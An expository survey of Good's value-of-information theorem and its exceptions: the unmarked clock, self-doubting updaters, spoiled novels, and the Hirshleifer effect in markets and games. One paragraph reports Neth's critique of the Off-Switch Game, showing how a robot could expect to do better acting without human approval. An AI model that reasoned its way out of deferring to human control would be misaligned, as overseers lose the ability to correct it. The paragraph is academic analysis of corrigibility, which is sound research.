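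Greaves and Wallace's proof has the same structure as Brown's but needs an extra premise. In Brown's theorem, the conditionalizer's act is the best one by her new credences because she chooses whichever act is best by them. She doesn't choose her credences for their expected accuracy, so Greaves and Wallace must assume that the measure of accuracy is *strictly proper*, meaning that someone with any given credences expects them to be more accurate than any others.

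The Brier score is strictly proper, but some natural measures are not. If the penalty were the distance from the truth, a credence of x would be penalized 1 − x for a true proposition and x for a false one. An agent with a credence of 0.64 in s1 would then expect a penalty of 0.4608 from keeping that credence, but only 0.36 from becoming certain of s1. The best plan by this measure would be to become certain of s1 after e1 and of s2 after e2.

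So the argument depends heavily on the reasons for requiring a strictly proper measure. *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* presents one from the philosopher James Joyce. Any probabilistic credences could be the only rational ones for an agent to have, because she could learn that they match the objective chances. If she then expected some other credences to be at least as accurate, she could rationally adopt those instead, so the first ones would not be the only rational ones. Alan Hájek has objected to Joyce's argument, so it is not settled that the measure must be strictly proper.

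With this premise, the accuracy result is stronger than Brown's in one respect. A rule that departs from conditionalization after even one signal with positive credence always has worse expected accuracy. Accuracy is measured on the credences themselves, so we don't need to find a decision where the difference matters.

Both results also limit which rules they compare. In *Best Laid Plans*, Topey describes a "truth rule" that assigns a credence of 1 to every truth and 0 to every falsehood. This rule would be more accurate than conditionalization, but Greaves and Wallace exclude it because the agent would have to respond to information she doesn't have. They count a rule as available only if it gives her the same credences in any two states in which she has the same evidence. The definition of a policy includes a similar restriction, since a policy assigns acts to signals. Without that restriction,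 the best plan in the worked example would be to take A in s1 and B in s2, which the agent can't carry out because she can't tell which state she is in.

Topey also considers rules that involve chance, such as flipping a coin to choose between two responses. These don't help, because the expected accuracy of a random mixture is an average of the expected accuracies of the rules in it. Likewise, choosing at random among the nine policies in the table can't yield more than 5.72.

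### What can be said without expected utility

Good's theorem combines the companion result with a much simpler claim about menus, which Ahmed and Salow call *Conditionality* and defend as a principle in its own right. According to this principle, a rational agent will make her act depend on the true answer to any question whenever she can do so for free.

A question here is a partition whose members are the possible answers. Making an act depend on a question means choosing from all the policies that assign an act to each answer. These include the constant policies, such as "take A whatever the answer", which form the diagonal of the table above. The highest figure in the table, 5.72, can't be lower than the highest on the diagonal, 4, because the diagonal is part of the table.

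This argument requires only that the agent's preferences are orderly enough to represent with numerical scores. She must not strictly prefer each of two acts to the other, and if she finds A at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, she must find A at least as good as C. The argument doesn't use probabilities, and many alternatives to expected utility theory satisfy its conditions.

Ahmed and Salow imagine a bettor who can't tell what a coin is made of but can program a computer to detect the material and place her bet accordingly. Conditionality applies to her even if she never finds out what the coin is made of, whereas Good's theorem doesn't. The possible answers must form a partition so that the plan gives exactly one instruction in every case. This requirement has nothing to do with how people learn. Suppose the plan is to buy a car if it is Japanese and not to buy it if it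 has four-wheel drive. Nobody could carry out this plan for a Toyota Land Cruiser, which meets both conditions, and it gives no guidance about a Citroën 2CV, which meets neither.

Deriving Good's theorem from Conditionality takes two more premises. The first, which Ahmed and Salow call *Questions*, is that every observation gives the complete answer to some question that one could specify in advance. In other words, signals form a partition. The second, which they call *Equivalence*, is that for a rational agent, learning the answer and then choosing has the same outcome as choosing in advance from all the policies that depend on the answer. If the agent maximizes expected utility and conditionalizes, Equivalence follows from the companion result, up to ties.

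Having more policies to choose from does not help an agent who will carry out a bad one. Suppose she knows that she would take B after e1 and A after e2. If she looks, her prior expected utility is 1.88, the lowest in the table, and she would do better to choose A or C without looking. Conditionality still holds in her case, because if she could program a computer to act for her, she would have it take A after e1 and B after e2.

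Ahmed and Salow note that Equivalence follows from Savage's *independence axiom* if the agent's preferences are orderly and satisfy a weak assumption about how they change when she learns something. Under this axiom, a preference between two acts depends only on the states in which their outcomes differ. It is the counterpart of separability for preferences, so whether the agent prefers A or C after e1 must not depend on what she would get after e2.

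### What each result assumes

The table lists the assumptions behind the two results. "Needed" means the standard proof uses the assumption, though a weaker one is sometimes enough.

| Assumption | Good's theorem: it is worth learning | Companion result: conditionalizing is the best response |
|---|---|---|
| The signals form a partition, and the agent learns which one is true | Needed | Needed |
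| She knows that she will conditionalize and maximize | Needed | Not needed to rank the plans |
| Her preferences fit expected utility theory | Needed | Needed |
| Learning leaves the acts and payoffs unchanged | Needed | Not needed |
| The probabilities of the states do not depend on her act or policy | Needed | Needed |
| Her payoff depends on the act she actually takes, and not on what she would have done after another signal | Needed | Needed |
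| She meets each signal at most once and forgets nothing | Needed | Needed |

The results differ when learning has side effects. Suppose looking at the signal lowers the agent's utility by 3 units. The best policy is still A after e1 and B after e2, but it is now worth 2.72, so she should choose A or C without looking. If she has to look anyway, conditionalizing is still the best way to use what she sees. Pettigrew (2012), in *Bayesian epistemology III*, proves the companion result in a form that allows the available acts to depend on the signal. Good's theorem can fail in that setting, because a signal might remove the act the agent would otherwise have taken.

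Another difference is that Good's proof assumes the agent is certain she will conditionalize and maximize expected utility. The companion result ranks plans by what they would achieve if she carried them out, so her doubts about whether she will don't affect the ranking.

The requirement about signals combines three conditions that Pettigrew separates: the agent becomes certain of what she learns, the things she might learn form a partition, and she already has a credence in each of them. Philosophers disagree about how often all three hold, but Pettigrew thinks they would agree that the conditions hold in some important cases, such as reading a digital bathroom scale, checking a bank balance or counting the spots on a ladybird.

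In Savage's theory, an agent's credence in a state is the same whichever act she is evaluating, a feature that Pettigrew calls act-state independence. Acts can still have effects. Braking affects whether a car stops, but we can define each state by what would happen if the driver braked and what would happen if she didn't, and her decision to brake doesn't change which of those states is actual. Act-state independence can fail if an agent's act is evidence about the state, or if a predictor has already reacted to her policy.

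The remaining assumptions keep the terms of the sum separate. If the same signal could arrive twice, changing the act assigned to it would change two choices at once. If the agent forgot what she knew earlier, her later credences might not match her earlier conditional credences. And if her preferences don't fit expected utility theory, what she would get after one signal can affect what she wants after another, as Hanany and Klibanoff show with bets on an urn of unknown composition.

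### Planning to conditionalize and actually doing it

The companion result concerns a plan that the agent makes before the signal arrives. Pettigrew distinguishes three norms called conditionalization, which concern how a person plans to update, how she is disposed to update, and how she actually updates. The theorems apply directly only to plans and dispositions.

Topey calls this premise *Follow-Through*: if an agent is required to plan to update by a certain rule when she receives some evidence, she is also required to update by that rule when she receives it. Without this premise, Greaves and Wallace's theorem shows only that, before hearing e1, she should expect a credence of 0.64 in s1 to be the most accurate response to it. After hearing e1, she knows something that her old credences did not reflect, and it isn't obvious why she must still follow the plan that was best according to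 them.

Ignoring the states that the evidence has ruled out doesn't avoid the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof of Theorem 12* states the accuracy result this way, for one piece of evidence at a time. But the calculation still weights the remaining states by the agent's original credences, so it doesn't explain why she should still be guided by them now.

Separability makes the worry less serious in the standard case. The part of the plan for e1 depends only on states in which e1 arrives, so the agent already took e1 into account when she made it. If she now has a credence of 0.5 in s1, she must have changed her mind about how strongly e1 supports s1, and nothing she has learned explains the change. This is a reason to criticize her, but it relies on a further principle, that opinions shouldn't change without new evidence. Declining the bet at 0.57 is the right choice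 by her present credence of 0.5.

A plan that would be best if carried out may also not be the best one for an agent to adopt, if she is likely to make mistakes in following it. Topey discusses a proposal by Miriam Schoenfield and Robert Steel to judge plans by the results of adopting them, which they think would avoid the conclusion that everyone should always plan to conditionalize. He argues that this change alone makes no difference to which rule comes out best. On his account, a rule is available to an agent only if she can reasonably be sure that she will follow it once she commits to it, and for such rules adopting and following have the same results. Greaves and Wallace's agents have no cognitive limits apart from their lack of information, and they know this, so they can be sure of following any rule that depends only on their evidence. An agent who knows that she makes calculation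 errors may have fewer rules available, and conditionalization may not be among them.

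## What if the agent cannot tell what it has learned, or may update wrongly?

Ahmed and Salow describe an agent who is bound to lose money if she takes a free and accurate look at a clock. The clock, borrowed from the philosopher Timothy Williamson, has no markings and a single hand, which points in one of 60 evenly spaced directions, numbered 0 to 59. Before looking, the agent thinks all the directions equally likely. She can see the hand's position only to within one step, so if it is at 52, she learns only that it is at 51, 52 or 53.

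She may buy either of two bets for 60 cents each. ODD pays $1 if the hand is at an odd number, and EVEN pays $1 if it is at an even one. If she doesn't look, each bet is worth 50 cents to her, so she buys neither.

Suppose she looks when the hand is at 52. She conditionalizes on "51, 52 or 53" and gives each position a credence of 1/3. Two of the three are odd, so ODD now seems worth about 67 cents, and she buys it. But 52 is even, so she loses her 60 cents. Wherever the hand is, looking misleads her about whether its position is odd or even, because both neighbours of an even number are odd and both neighbours of an odd number are even.

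| Hand at | What she learns | Credence in "odd" | Bet she buys | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50, 51 or 52 | 1/3 | EVEN | −60 cents |
| 52 | 51, 52 or 53 | 2/3 | ODD | −60 cents |
| 53 | 52, 53 or 54 | 1/3 | EVEN | −60 cents |

She can work out in advance that looking will certainly cost her 60 cents, so she should prefer not to look, and should even pay a little to avoid it.

She can't correct the mistake afterwards because she can't tell exactly what she has learned. She knows that she learns "51, 52 or 53" only when the hand is at 52, so she could work out the hand's position if she knew that this was what she had learned. But for all she can tell, the hand is at 53 and she has learned "52, 53 or 54".

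### Where the proof fails

The possible pieces of evidence overlap. Position 52 is compatible with all three in the table, whereas in a partition it would belong to only one. Each of the 60 possible pieces of evidence has a prior probability of 3/60, so their probabilities add up to 3 instead of 1, and Good's weighted sum over signals is no longer an average.

Good's proof also assumes that the agent receives a piece of evidence in exactly those states where it is true. On the clock, "51, 52 or 53" is true at three positions, but she receives it only at 52. After conditionalizing on it, she picks the act that does best on average over all three. Her prior expected utility depends only on how that act does at 52, since at 51 and 53 she would have had other evidence and bought the other bet. So the companion result fails too, because conditionalizing is a worse plan than always refusing both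 bets.

Imprecision alone would do no harm. Suppose she reads a display instead of glancing at the hand, and the display shows the true position or one of its two neighbours, each with probability 1/3. If it shows 52, she again gives 51, 52 and 53 a credence of 1/3 each and again buys ODD. But this time she wins in two cases out of three, and expects to gain 6⅔ cents. The numbers on the display form a partition because she can always tell which one she has seen.

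The harm also depends on what she has to decide. If the bets were on whether the hand is between 0 and 29 or between 30 and 59, she would always pick the winning bet after a glance, and looking would be worth 40 cents. Pettigrew makes the same point with a twelve-position clock.

### Three objections to the clock

Some philosophers hold that a person can always tell what her evidence is, in which case the description of the clock must be wrong. Ahmed and Salow grant that this view is natural, but they think their conflicting description of the glance is natural too. Stewart Cohen and Juan Comesaña, building on work by Robert Stalnaker, have a rival account of such cases on which Good's theorem would hold for the clock, though Williamson and others have criticized it. Ahmed and Salow leave the dispute open. They claim only that "look before you leap, if looking is free" was supposed to be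 a platitude, and that it isn't one if it depends on a disputed theory of perception.

Salow has argued for the opposite side in his own work. According to Pettigrew, Salow and J. Dmitri Gallow think people should not be able to put themselves in a position where rational updating is guaranteed to raise their credence in something false. Salow concludes that evidence never behaves as it does in the clock example, and Gallow proposes a different updating rule. Pettigrew accepts both the example and conditionalization. He sees no paradox, because an agent who cares whether the number is odd or even can decline to look.

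Another objection is that an agent who doesn't know what her evidence is can't act on it. Ahmed and Salow reply with the example of the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus's dog. The dog comes to a place where three paths meet, smells that its quarry took neither of the first two, and runs down the third. Its choice is rational given what it believes, although it has no opinions about its own beliefs. A weaker version of the objection requires only that the agent know which bet she prefers. This rules out the original case, because she doesn't know that after looking. But a modified case meets the requirement. In it, she gets a slightly longer look when the number is odd, long enough to identify it exactly, and can't tell long looks from short ones. She then always favours ODD, with a credence of 1 or 2/3, and knows that she will. Half the time she wins 40 cents and half the time she loses 60, so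 looking still costs her 10 cents on average.

The third objection is that her credences need not be uniform. A glance at a hand pointing to 52 might make her more confident of 52 than of its neighbours, say 0.8 for 52 and 0.1 for each neighbour. She would then buy EVEN and win. Ahmed and Salow concede this, but point out that she still favours the wrong answer whenever her credence in each neighbour is above 1/4. With credences of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, for example, she has a credence of 0.6 in the wrong answer, and would buy the losing bet at 55 cents.

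They add that her record could support a flat distribution if, over many trials, a third of her guesses were right and the rest were off by one step. This shows that the case is possible, which is enough for their argument about platitudes, but not that anyone's eyesight is like this. With more sharply peaked credences, the same agent should look.

### Conditions weaker than a partition

Good's theorem can hold even when the agent's possible evidence does not form a partition. In 1989 the economist John Geanakoplos gave three conditions on evidence that together guarantee the theorem for any agent who conditionalizes, whatever her prior credences and whatever decision she faces. Pettigrew states them as follows.

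- The evidence is true in every state.
- If the evidence in one state leaves a second state open, and the evidence in the second leaves a third open, then the evidence in the first leaves the third open too.
- Any two possible pieces of evidence are either incompatible or *nested*, which means that one of them entails the other.

The clock meets only the first condition. When the clock reads 52, the evidence leaves 53 open, and when it reads 53, the evidence leaves 54 open, but the evidence at 52 rules out 54. The evidence at 52 ("51, 52 or 53") also overlaps with the evidence at 53 ("52, 53 or 54"), although neither entails the other.

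Some accounts of scepticism describe evidence that meets all three conditions without forming a partition. On these accounts, a person who is awake can tell that she is awake, but a dreamer can't tell that she is dreaming. Suppose someone with a credence of 1/2 in each possibility considers whether she is awake before making a choice. If she is dreaming, her evidence rules out nothing and she chooses as she would have anyway. If she is awake, she becomes certain that she is and chooses the best act for someone awake. She can't lose by considering the question, even though her credence that she is awake rises on average from 1/2 to 3/4.

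Kevin Dorst and colleagues gave a different kind of condition in 2021. Theirs, which they call *Total Trust*, concerns the agent's present opinion of her later credences. Take any quantity X and any number t. Total Trust requires that

E(X | her later credences expect X to be at least t) ≥ t,

where E is her expectation now. So if she were told only that she will later expect at least 5 mm of rain, she should already expect at least 5 mm. Pettigrew reports their theorem that Total Trust is necessary as well as sufficient. It holds exactly when, for every decision she might face, she expects to do at least as well by learning first.

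When there are two acts, the condition is sufficient because it ensures that, by her present judgement, switching does no harm. Let X be the utility of the act she now rejects minus the utility of the one she now prefers. She will switch only if her later expectation of X is at least 0. By Total Trust, her present expectation of X, given that her later one is at least 0, is also at least 0. The clock case violates Total Trust. Let X now be the payout of ODD and t be 2/3 of a dollar. Her later expectation of X is at least t exactly when the hand is at an even number, and then ODD pays nothing.

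An agent who lacks Total Trust should refuse to learn before some decisions, but not necessarily before all. Pettigrew shows that she may even want evidence that is always false. Suppose there are four equally likely states. One act yields 1, 2, −1 and −1 in these states, and another always yields 0. In the first state she will "learn" that the second is actual, and in the second that the first is. The third and fourth states are swapped in the same way. She will therefore take the first act in exactly the states where it is better. This gives her an expected utility of 3/4, compared with 1/4 if she chooses without the evidence.

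### Conditionalizing on the fact that one learned it

Another of Pettigrew's examples concerns a handkerchief that is equally likely to be rose, teal or ochre. Its owner will say "rose or teal" if it is rose or teal, and "teal or ochre" if it is ochre. The agent knows this, and can take a gamble that yields 3 if the handkerchief is teal and −2 otherwise. Before he speaks, the gamble has an expected utility of −1/3, so she declines it.

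If she conditionalizes on what the owner says, her credence in teal will rise to 1/2 whichever answer he gives. She will then value the gamble at 1/2 and take it. Since she will take it in every case, listening lowers her expected payoff by 1/3, judged by her present credences.

She should instead conditionalize on the fact that the owner made his statement, which is more informative than the statement's content. He says "teal or ochre" only if the handkerchief is ochre, so on hearing those words she should become certain that it is ochre. She then takes the gamble after "rose or teal" and declines it after "teal or ochre", for an expected utility of (−2 + 3 + 0)/3 = 1/3, so listening is now worthwhile.

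Miriam Schoenfield proved in 2017 that this holds for any kind of evidence. Among plans that prescribe the same credences whenever the evidence is the same, the one with the highest prior expected utility is to respond to e by conditionalizing on the proposition that one has learned e. The agent has exactly one total body of evidence in each state, so propositions of the form "I learned e" form a partition even if the pieces of evidence overlap. Brown's argument for conditionalization and Good's theorem therefore apply to these propositions. If the pieces of evidence already form a partition, the agent learns e exactly when e is true, and Schoenfield's plan is ordinary conditionalization.

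In the clock example, her plan is for an agent who has learned "51, 52 or 53" to become certain that the hand is at 52. The agent would then win 40 cents every time. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone could carry out this plan, since it seems to require the agent to know what she has learned. A defender can answer that conditionalizing on e also seems to require this. The problem doesn't arise in the handkerchief example, because the agent can hear which words the owner used.

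For the clock, the difficulty seems to come from how the theorem defines an available plan. The evidence is different at every position, so even a plan that names the exact position counts as available, even though the example assumes the agent can't see the exact position. If that definition is too generous, Schoenfield's theorem gives the best plan for someone who could follow it, and the agent with limited eyesight should still refuse to look.

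### Learning that makes nothing certain

In each of these cases the agent becomes certain of something. Often experience only makes a proposition more probable, as when someone sees a piece of cloth in poor light and becomes fairly confident that it is green. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases. Suppose an experience directly changes the agent's credences in the members of a partition, X₁, X₂ and so on, and leaves her credences conditional on each of them unchanged. Her new credence in any other proposition Y should then be

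P_new(Y) = Σ P(Y | Xᵢ) × P_new(Xᵢ), summing over the members of the partition.

Ordinary conditionalization is the case in which one member gets a credence of 1.

For example, the earlier signals e1 and e2 are equally likely and would move the agent's credence in s1 from 0.4 to 0.64 or 0.16. Suppose she only glimpses the signal, which leaves her with a credence of 0.9 in one and 0.1 in the other. If she leans towards e1, her credence in s1 becomes 0.9 × 0.64 + 0.1 × 0.16 = 0.592, and act A has an expected utility of 5.92. If she leans towards e2, it becomes 0.208, and act B has an expected utility of 4.752. The average is 5.336, so the glimpse is worth 1.336, compared with 1.72 for a clear view.

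This calculation assumes that she trusts her own glimpses. If she thought that a glimpse could leave her 90% sure of e1 when the signal was really e2 half the time, she would have no reason to count on those gains. Skyrms states the assumption as *condition M*. Her present credence in any proposition q, given that her later credences will be P\*, should equal the credence that P\* gives to q:

P(q | her later credences are P\*) = P\*(q).

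In the example, this requires her to expect that nine out of ten glimpses that would leave her 90% sure of e1 will be glimpses of e1.

Graves used condition M to extend Good's theorem to Jeffrey's rule, and Skyrms explains how the proof works. The agent may be unable to describe what a glimpse is like, but she can describe the credences it might leave her with. "I will be 90% sure of e1" and "I will be 90% sure of e2" are propositions, and exactly one of them will be true. By condition M, her credences will change as if she had learned one of these propositions and conditionalized on it. Good's proof then applies, with these propositions as the signals.

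Skyrms found that Jeffrey's rule isn't needed either. An agent might expect to change her mind just by thinking a problem through, without observing anything new. As long as she satisfies condition M, she expects to choose at least as well afterwards. In the proof, the condition guarantees that her later credences average to her present ones, which the geometric argument uses. It also guarantees that the utility she will later expect from her choice equals, on average, the utility she now expects from it.

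The clock example meets the first of these requirements but not the second. Her credence in "odd" is 1/2 before she looks, and afterwards it is equally likely to be 2/3 or 1/3. She knows that after looking she will expect to gain 6⅔ cents. But she now expects to lose 60 cents, because her current credence in "odd", given that it will later be 2/3, is zero. An agent who conditionalizes on a partition always meets condition M, so the difference between the two requirements never appears in Good's setting.

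Skyrms illustrates the failure of condition M with Ulysses, who must sail past the sirens. Ulysses believes that the rocks are dangerous, and that the sirens' song can make men stop believing it. Conditional on his later having a credence below 0.1 that the rocks are dangerous, his current credence that they are dangerous is well above 0.1, because he would attribute the change to the song and not to any discovery about the rocks. He therefore takes steps to avoid hearing the song, and to prevent himself from acting on it if he does.

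So an agent can reasonably refuse an experience she doesn't regard as learning. Skyrms also gives a betting argument for condition M, like the Dutch Strategy Argument for conditionalization. When there are finitely many later credences an agent might have, she is open to a guaranteed loss if and only if she violates the condition. Being open to such a loss seems a poor reason to criticize Ulysses before he hears the song, since his present opinions are sensible and anyone who made money from him would be exploiting what the song did to him.

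Skyrms and Simon Huttegger have suggested turning the theorem into a definition, so that a change of credence counts as genuine learning only if the agent would want it before every possible decision. This excludes changes caused by sirens, hallucinogenic drugs and blows to the head. Pettigrew thinks it excludes too much, because it also excludes a glance at the clock, which looks like learning since it gives the agent true information and rules out 57 of the 60 positions. If he is right, condition M describes only one kind of learning, the kind that Good's theorem covers.

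### An agent who doubts her own updating

Ulysses is almost sure that he will be misled. Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* considers agents who doubt themselves only slightly. Good's theorem doesn't cover them, even if they always conditionalize, because they aren't certain that they will.

Neth thinks few of us should be certain that we will conditionalize. Whether a person will do so is an empirical question about her brain, which might be injured. Psychologists have found that people make systematic mistakes with probabilities, such as expecting tails because a fair coin has just landed heads. And if an agent gives zero credence to failing to conditionalize, no evidence can raise that credence by conditionalization, even evidence that she has taken a drug that impairs her reasoning.

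In one of his examples, someone will toss a coin twice, and Ann may bet on the second toss. She doesn't know whether the coin is biased. Before the first toss, she thinks heads and tails are equally likely on the second. If the first toss lands heads, she thinks the second has a 2/3 probability of landing heads too, and likewise for tails. She can decline to bet, make a moderate bet on either side that wins 1 or loses 1, or make a reckless bet on either side that wins 2 or loses 10. She can look at the first toss before choosing.

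If she chooses now, the best she can expect is 0. If she sees heads and conditionalizes, she makes the moderate bet on heads, which is worth 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. But she has a credence of ε that she will give the first toss too much weight and make the reckless bet. By her present conditional credences, that bet is worth 2/3 × 2 − 1/3 × 10 = −2. (Neth supposes that the mistake would raise her credence in heads to 0.9, at which the moderate and reckless bets are exactly tied, so it must in fact raise it a little further.) The case of tails is the same, so the prior expected utility of looking is

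(1 − ε)/3 − 2ε.

This is negative if ε is more than 1/7. Looking is still worth about 0.22 to her if her doubt is 5%, but about −0.13 if it is 20%, in which case she should choose without looking.

Neth also proves that any doubt about updating correctly, however small, makes it rational to refuse free information before some decision. He uses the same kind of bet as the argument that rival updating rules do worse than conditionalization. Its price lies between the credence Ann should move to on learning e and a higher one she might move to by mistake. The bet is cancelled if e doesn't arrive, so she would decline it both now and after updating correctly, and learning can change her decision only by leading her to buy the bet by mistake. The proof assumes that her mistakes are unrelated to which act is actually best, which excludes someone who departs from conditionalization because she is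 clairvoyant. Under the same assumption, doubts about updating cannot increase the value of information.

Conditionalizing is still the best plan for Ann, and her doubt affects only whether she should look. Neth's proof also depends on a decision designed around her possible mistake. When the doubt is small, she should refuse information only if she would lose much more from a mistake than she would gain from using the information correctly.

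Neth thinks this explains some familiar behaviour. A patient may decline a blood test because a small rise within the normal range would worry her more than she now thinks it should, and lead to needless further tests. Teachers hide the names on essays to avoid giving too much weight to a student's earlier marks. Other explanations are possible, such as a dislike of bad news, and Neth claims only that his is plausible.

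Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, uses this point against a proposal for keeping artificial agents under human control. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, models a robot that aims to satisfy a human's preferences but is uncertain what they are. It can act, switch itself off, or propose an action for her to approve or reject. If she approves exactly those actions that don't harm her, the robot never expects to lose by letting her decide, for much the same reason that information is never harmful in Good's theorem. Neth objects that exact conditionalization is computationally intractable in general, so a robot may doubt its own updating and prefer not to learn. His separate objection applies even if all of Good's assumptions hold. Suppose the robot thinks that booking a certain hotel would give the human a utility between −10 and 90, with every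 value equally likely. Booking without asking has an expected utility of 40, and letting her decide has an expected utility of 40.5 if her answer is always right. If the chance that her answer is wrong is more than about 1.2%, the robot does better to book without asking. This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, because a robot that lets her decide can't ignore her answer. With a 2% chance of error, a robot that could hear her answer and still choose for itself would book the hotel whatever she said.

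## When can information that costs nothing still do harm?

An agent can have good reason not to look at evidence even if she would know exactly what she had learned and is certain to conditionalize on it correctly. Good's proof compares choosing now with choosing later from the same acts at the same payoffs, but looking sometimes changes the acts, the payoffs, or what other people do.

### The spoiled novel and the spent match

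Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, adapts an example from Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele. A reader can choose between a crime novel and a biography, and prefers the novel because she likes the suspense. She could first read a plot summary that names the villain, but this would spoil the novel. Suppose the novel is worth 10 to her unspoiled and 3 spoiled, and the biography is worth 6. Without the summary she reads the novel and gets 10, but with it she switches to the biography and gets 6, so the summary has a value of −4 even though it is free and accurate.

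Good's proof assumes that an act a yields the same utility u(a, s) in state s whether or not the agent has looked at the evidence. That assumption fails here because the reader's enjoyment depends on whether she knows who the villain is, not on who it is. If she conditionalized only on "the butler did it", she would still expect 10 from the novel. But she has also learned that she knows the butler did it, and conditionalizing on this as well lowers her expectation to 3.

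In the handkerchief example, the owner was going to speak in any case, so the propositions of the form "I learned e" covered every state. The reader's propositions cover only the states in which she reads the summary. As Schwarz points out, they therefore don't partition all the possibilities she considers beforehand, and her present opinion of the novel need not be an average of the opinions she would have after reading the summary. But if she is going to read the summary anyway, they do cover every remaining possibility. Her best plan is then to read the biography whoever the villain is, and she will do so if she conditionalizes.

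In the novel example, looking changes a payoff. Looking can also make an act unavailable, as in Skyrms's example from an Abbott and Costello film. Costello has to keep a match dry until they need it, but he lights it to check that it is dry, so they can no longer use it.

Suppose that lighting a lamp with the match is worth 10, that fetching a torch instead is worth 4, and that Costello has a credence of 0.9 that the match is dry. If he doesn't test the match, striking it to light the lamp has an expected utility of 9. A test that left the match intact would raise this to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4. Striking the match to test it leaves him with only the torch, worth 4. The information alone adds 0.4 to his expected utility, but losing the match subtracts 5.4. After the test, he should still conditionalize on the result, which includes the fact that he no longer has a usable match.

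### Was the information really free?

A reader who commented on Schwarz's post suggested that reading a novel to discover the villain and reading it when one already knows are two different acts. If so, the summary removes an option, and the theorem doesn't apply. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* describes a similar reply, which says that apparent exceptions to the theorem involve a hidden cost of learning. Wheeler doesn't think this explains every exception, but it fits these two, because the summary takes away the reader's suspense and the test takes away Costello's match.

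The reply protects the theorem by making its condition harder to check. A summary that takes no money and almost no effort to read can still do harm, so "never refuse free information" is poor advice unless one already knows what looking will change. The reply also risks counting any reluctance to look as a cost, which would make the theorem compatible with everything people do.

The theorem still limits how much an agent can reasonably give up to avoid information. Suppose looking lowers the payoff of each act in each state by at most c. After looking, she could still take the act she would have taken without looking, and lose at most c. Conditionalizing and then choosing the best act is at least as good, so she should never give up more than c to avoid looking. For the reader, c is 7, the difference between the fresh novel and the spoiled one. She loses only 4, because she can switch to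 the biography.

If looking doesn't change any payoffs or remove any acts, the cost c is zero, and an agent who meets Good's other assumptions has no reason to refuse to look. The hidden-cost reply doesn't apply to the unmarked clock, because glancing at the clock doesn't change the payoff of any bet.

### News that prevents insurance

In a market, an agent's options depend on what other people will agree to, and this can change when they hear the news. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, showed that traders may be willing to pay to keep information from becoming public.

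Suppose next summer is equally likely to be wet or dry. Wanda will have 100 if it is wet and nothing if it is dry, and the reverse is true for Dan. For both, utility is the square root of wealth, so they prefer a certain 50 to an even chance of 100 or nothing. If they don't trade, each has an expected utility of ½ × √100 + ½ × √0 = 5. If they agree to split the 100 equally, each is sure of 50, which has a utility of √50, or about 7.07.

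Now suppose that, before they can make this agreement, a reliable forecaster publicly announces the weather. If it will be wet, Wanda knows she will have 100 and Dan nothing, so she has no reason to share. If it will be dry, their positions are reversed. Either way they don't trade, so before the announcement each has an expected utility of only 5. To stop the announcement, each would give up as much as 25 of the 50 that the agreement would guarantee, because √25 = 5.

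Wanda can't make Dan ignore the announcement, even if she ignores it herself. If she offers to share regardless of the forecast, he will accept when it is wet and refuse when it is dry, so she will end up with 50 or nothing, for an expected utility of about 3.54. Conditionalizing on the forecast and keeping what she has is therefore still her best response, although she would prefer that there had been no announcement.

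If Wanda alone hears the forecast, and Dan doesn't suspect it, he will still offer to share. She accepts if it will be dry and declines if it will be wet. Good's theorem applies because his offer doesn't depend on whether she has heard the forecast, and her expected utility rises to about 8.54. But if Dan knows that she has heard it, he can work out that she will accept only when he would lose 50 by sharing. He withdraws the offer, and both are back to 5. Wheeler cites the economist George Akerlof's best-known example of this problem, in which buyers stay away from used cars because the dealer knows which ones are bad.

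| What happens | Wanda's wealth if wet | Wanda's wealth if dry | Her prior expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree to share and there is no announcement | 50 | 50 | 7.07 |
| They agree to share before the announcement | 50 | 50 | 7.07 |
| The announcement comes before they can agree | 100 | 0 | 5 |
| Wanda alone hears the forecast, and Dan doesn't suspect it | 100 | 50 | 8.54 |
| Wanda alone hears the forecast, and Dan knows it | 100 | 0 | 5 |

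The harm from a public announcement depends on its timing. If Wanda and Dan have a binding agreement before the forecaster speaks, the announcement changes nothing. Hirshleifer thought it more reasonable to assume that people have already traded when news arrives, which makes the effect less of a threat in well-developed markets. Hatchondo (2005), in *The Value of Information with Heterogeneous Agents and Partially Revealing Prices*, gives a case where insurance may not be secure. In a survey of people whose relatives had a hereditary form of breast and ovarian cancer, 57% declined a free test for the gene responsible, and one reason they gave was that they might lose their health insurance.

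Hatchondo credits Jacques Drèze with first noticing that information could have negative value in this way, though economists call it the Hirshleifer effect. Edward Schlee later studied markets where people trade only after a public signal. According to Hatchondo, Schlee found that better information typically makes everyone worse off when the total amount to share is certain, as it is for Wanda and Dan. In *Dynamic consistency, valuable information and subjective beliefs*, Galanis (2021) reports a more general result, that in competitive markets of this kind, information that is valuable to each person separately has no value to them as public information.

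These results are about sharing a fixed total. Hirshleifer noted that public information can also help people produce more, by directing investment to where it will be useful. If knowing the weather let Wanda and Dan each grow an extra 12.5, whichever weather came, the gain would exactly make up for the lost insurance, since ½ × √112.5 + ½ × √12.5 is also about 7.07. *The Two Faces of Information* similarly compares the insurance people get from a market with their ability to protect themselves by reacting to shocks. Public information weakens the first and strengthens the second, so its effect depends on which matters more.

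### Being known to know

Games provide simpler examples, because the other player's reaction is part of the problem. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014), in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, mention games in which moving first is an advantage and seeing the first move hurts the second player. Suppose two firms with no costs sell the same product at a price of 12 minus their total output. If they choose their outputs at the same time, each produces 4 and earns 16. If the second firm can see the first firm's output before choosing its own, and the first firm knows this, the first produces 6. The second firm's best response is then to produce 3, and it earns only 9.

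In another game, devised by the economist Martin Osborne, a player is worse off knowing which of two equally likely states holds. Rose, who doesn't know the state, chooses Top or Bottom, and at the same time Colin chooses Left, Middle or Right. Each cell of the table gives Rose's payoff and then Colin's.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, Top | 1, ⅔ | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| State 1, Bottom | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |
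| State 2, Top | 1, ⅔ | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| State 2, Bottom | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |

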